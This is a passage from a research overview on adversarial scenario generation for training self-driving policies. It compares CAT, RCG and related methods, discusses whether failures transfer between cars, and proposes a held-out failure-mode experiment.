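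Ding and colleagues trained no agents on only one failure mode, so we can't tell whether PPO and A2C struggled with the variety of the scenarios or with their difficulty. The training and test scenarios also came from the same generator, so the agents that improved may be no better at handling failure modes it never produced. Ding and colleagues warn that their conclusions may hold only in this environment.

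### Fewer crashes, but more cars leaving the road

A fixed set of failures becomes less useful as the car learns to avoid them. Closed-loop adversarial training therefore generates new attacks throughout training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, do this by changing the path of one other vehicle in recorded traffic. A prediction model proposes 32 paths for that vehicle, and CAT chooses the one with the highest value of

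P(path) × Σⱼ P(runⱼ) × c(path, runⱼ)

The sum covers the car's last five runs in the same scene, so the attacks change as the car's driving changes. P(path) is how likely a real driver is to take the path, and P(runⱼ) is how likely the car's policy was to produce run j. The last factor, c, is 0.99^k if the path and the run lead to a collision at time step k, and 0 if they don't collide, so earlier collisions count slightly more.

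Zhang and colleagues trained driving policies on 400 scenes from the Waymo dataset and tested them on another 100.

| Attacks during training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| From hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Generated before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Generated during training by CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

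The policy trained with CAT had an advantage because the test used the same type of attack it had trained on. Recorded traffic is a fairer test, and there its crash rate was still a third lower than after training without attacks. Training on hand-written attacks also reduced crashes, but it made ordinary driving worse, because the car became overcautious and completed ten percentage points less of its route.

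These results support adapting the attacks to the car, but they don't isolate the effect of variety. CAT picks one likely collision per scene and has no reward for finding different kinds of collision. Updating the attacks probably made them more varied during training, but it also made them better suited to the car's current weaknesses.

In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training also helps against attacks from other generators. Their method modifies CAT, or a similar tool called SEAL, to favour paths that resemble known unsafe behaviour. A neural network trained on ordinary traffic and 144 real crash scenes from surveillance videos measures this resemblance.

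Stoler and colleagues tested each driving policy in seven settings, and the table shows success rates for four of them. The other three were harder recorded scenes and attacks from the two versions of RCG. They report crashes and road departures only as averages over all seven settings.

| Attacks during training | Success, recorded traffic | Success, GOOSE attacks | Success, CAT attacks | Success, SEAL attacks | Average crash rate | Average rate of leaving the road |
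|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.0% | 31.5% | 31.2% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| GOOSE | 43.5% | 36.3% | 25.7% | 26.2% | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| CAT | 50.5% | 36.8% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 52.2% | 41.2% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 54.5% | 39.2% | 34.0% | 35.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 55.5% | 46.0% | 38.0% | 38.2% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Training with CAT lowered the crash rate by 10.5 percentage points but raised the rate of leaving the road by 9.8, so the average success rate hardly changed. Against GOOSE's attacks, the CAT-trained policy did worse than one trained without attacks. Training with GOOSE was worse still, lowering the success rate in all seven settings, including against GOOSE's own attacks.

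RCG improved the average success rate by 3.6 percentage points with CAT and 3.0 with SEAL. The 9.2% gain in the paper's abstract is a relative figure. Most of the improvement came from policies staying on the road more often, since crash rates barely changed. Stoler and colleagues trained each policy only four times, and results varied considerably between runs, so small differences in individual settings are unreliable.

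RCG's attacks were also milder. On average, the policies succeeded about 39% of the time against RCG's attacks, compared with 32% against CAT's and 33% against SEAL's. Policies learned more from these milder attacks, which suggests that training on extreme attacks can make a car overreact. But RCG changes how realistic and severe the attacks are, and the study doesn't count how many failure modes the attacks cover.

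One way to preserve ordinary driving skill is to limit how much a planner can change. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, keep a frozen copy of the original planner for comparison. For each attack, they calculate

regret = utility of the original planner − utility of the new planner

where utility rewards progress and subtracts penalties for failures such as collisions and leaving the road. Training reduces the regret in the worst cases while keeping the new planner's behaviour close to the original's. If no planner could have avoided a crash, both utilities are low and the regret is near zero. Hopeless scenarios should therefore put little pressure on the planner to become timid. The limit could be a drawback if the original planner has many different weaknesses, because correcting all of them may require larger changes.

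### Whether failures transfer between systems

A retrained car is in effect a new system, so developers need to know whether scenarios that made one system fail also challenge another. The simplest test is to generate scenarios against one system and replay them unchanged on a second, as ScenePilot does with several controllers.

The result means little unless we know how often the second system fails anyway. Zhang and colleagues used CAT to attack three drivers in the same 100 scenes. One repeats the recorded route, one uses IDM and one is a trained policy.

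| Driver | Crash rate without an attack | Crash rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded route | 0% | 91% |
| IDM | 34% | 86% |
| Trained policy | 14% | 69% |

IDM already crashed in about a third of the scenes without an attack, and the attacks raised its crash rate by 52 percentage points, to 86%. These figures don't measure transfer, because CAT could adapt its attack to each driver using that driver's earlier runs.

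A failure can transfer from one system to another because both share a weakness or because the crash was unavoidable. A failure may also not transfer even if both systems have the same fault. For example, if the second car travels at 10 metres per second and reaches a junction one second later than the first did, it is 10 metres behind the first car's position when the other vehicle crosses. The second car avoids the collision, although it may be just as bad at noticing crossing traffic. Searching again near the original scenario would show whether it has the same fault.

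How well failures transfer also depends on what the second system has learned. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment, adversaries from other training runs did great harm to robots trained against one adversary, but much less to robots trained against three. A low transfer rate could therefore mean that the attack exploits a quirk of the first system or that the second system is robust.

### Holding out whole failure modes

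A car trained on failures from four modes should do better in those modes than a car trained on only one of them, because its training covered all four. A stronger claim is that varied training also prepares a car for failure modes that nobody has found. To test this, researchers would have to hold out entire failure modes from training instead of individual scenarios.

Suppose a car has five known failure modes, A to E. A fair experiment could proceed as follows:

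1. Set aside all failures from E.
2. Assemble a narrow training set of 200 failures from A and a diverse set of 50 failures each from A, B, C and D.
3. Retrain one copy of the car on each set and a third on 200 ordinary scenarios, with the same number of training steps.
4. Test all three copies on E, on new failures from the other modes and in ordinary traffic.
5. Repeat the experiment with each mode held out in turn.

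The copy that trains on ordinary scenarios is important because retraining can change how a neural network behaves everywhere. Some old failures will disappear by chance, even if the network has learned nothing from other failures. The table shows two possible outcomes for the diverse set. (The numbers are invented.)

| Training set | Failure rate in A | Failure rate in B, C and D | Failure rate in E |
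|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Narrow | 5% | 65% | 68% |
| Diverse, first possible outcome | 15% | 15% | 68% |
| Diverse, second possible outcome | 15% | 15% | 35% |

In the first outcome, the diverse set is useful only because it covers more modes. In the second, the car has also learned something that helps in E. In both outcomes, the narrow set gives the best result in A because it has four times as many examples of that mode. If A causes most real accidents, a developer might reasonably prefer the narrow set.

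The choice of modes could easily decide the result. If B is braking too late for cyclists from the right and E is the same failure for cyclists from the left, an improvement in E would be no surprise. Grouping failures by root cause would make the test more demanding. Researchers would also need to measure how far and how fast the car drives in ordinary traffic, because a car that has only become slower might crash less in all five modes.

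None of the four training studies above ran this experiment. Vinitsky and colleagues came closest. They kept the amount of training equal and tested on new kinds of disturbance, but they didn't control how varied the adversaries were. Ding and colleagues used the same generator for training and testing. Zhang and colleagues held out scenes, and Stoler and colleagues held out both scenes and generators, but a held-out generator can produce the same failure mode as one used in training.

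Computing costs need not prevent such an experiment, at least with simple robots. The full rotation would need five copies trained on narrow sets, five on diverse sets and one on ordinary scenarios. Training each copy ten times would take 110 runs. Vinitsky and colleagues estimated that repeating the 150 training runs behind their main comparison would cost about $100. A detailed driving simulator would be far more expensive, and researchers would first have to find and sort enough failures in each mode.
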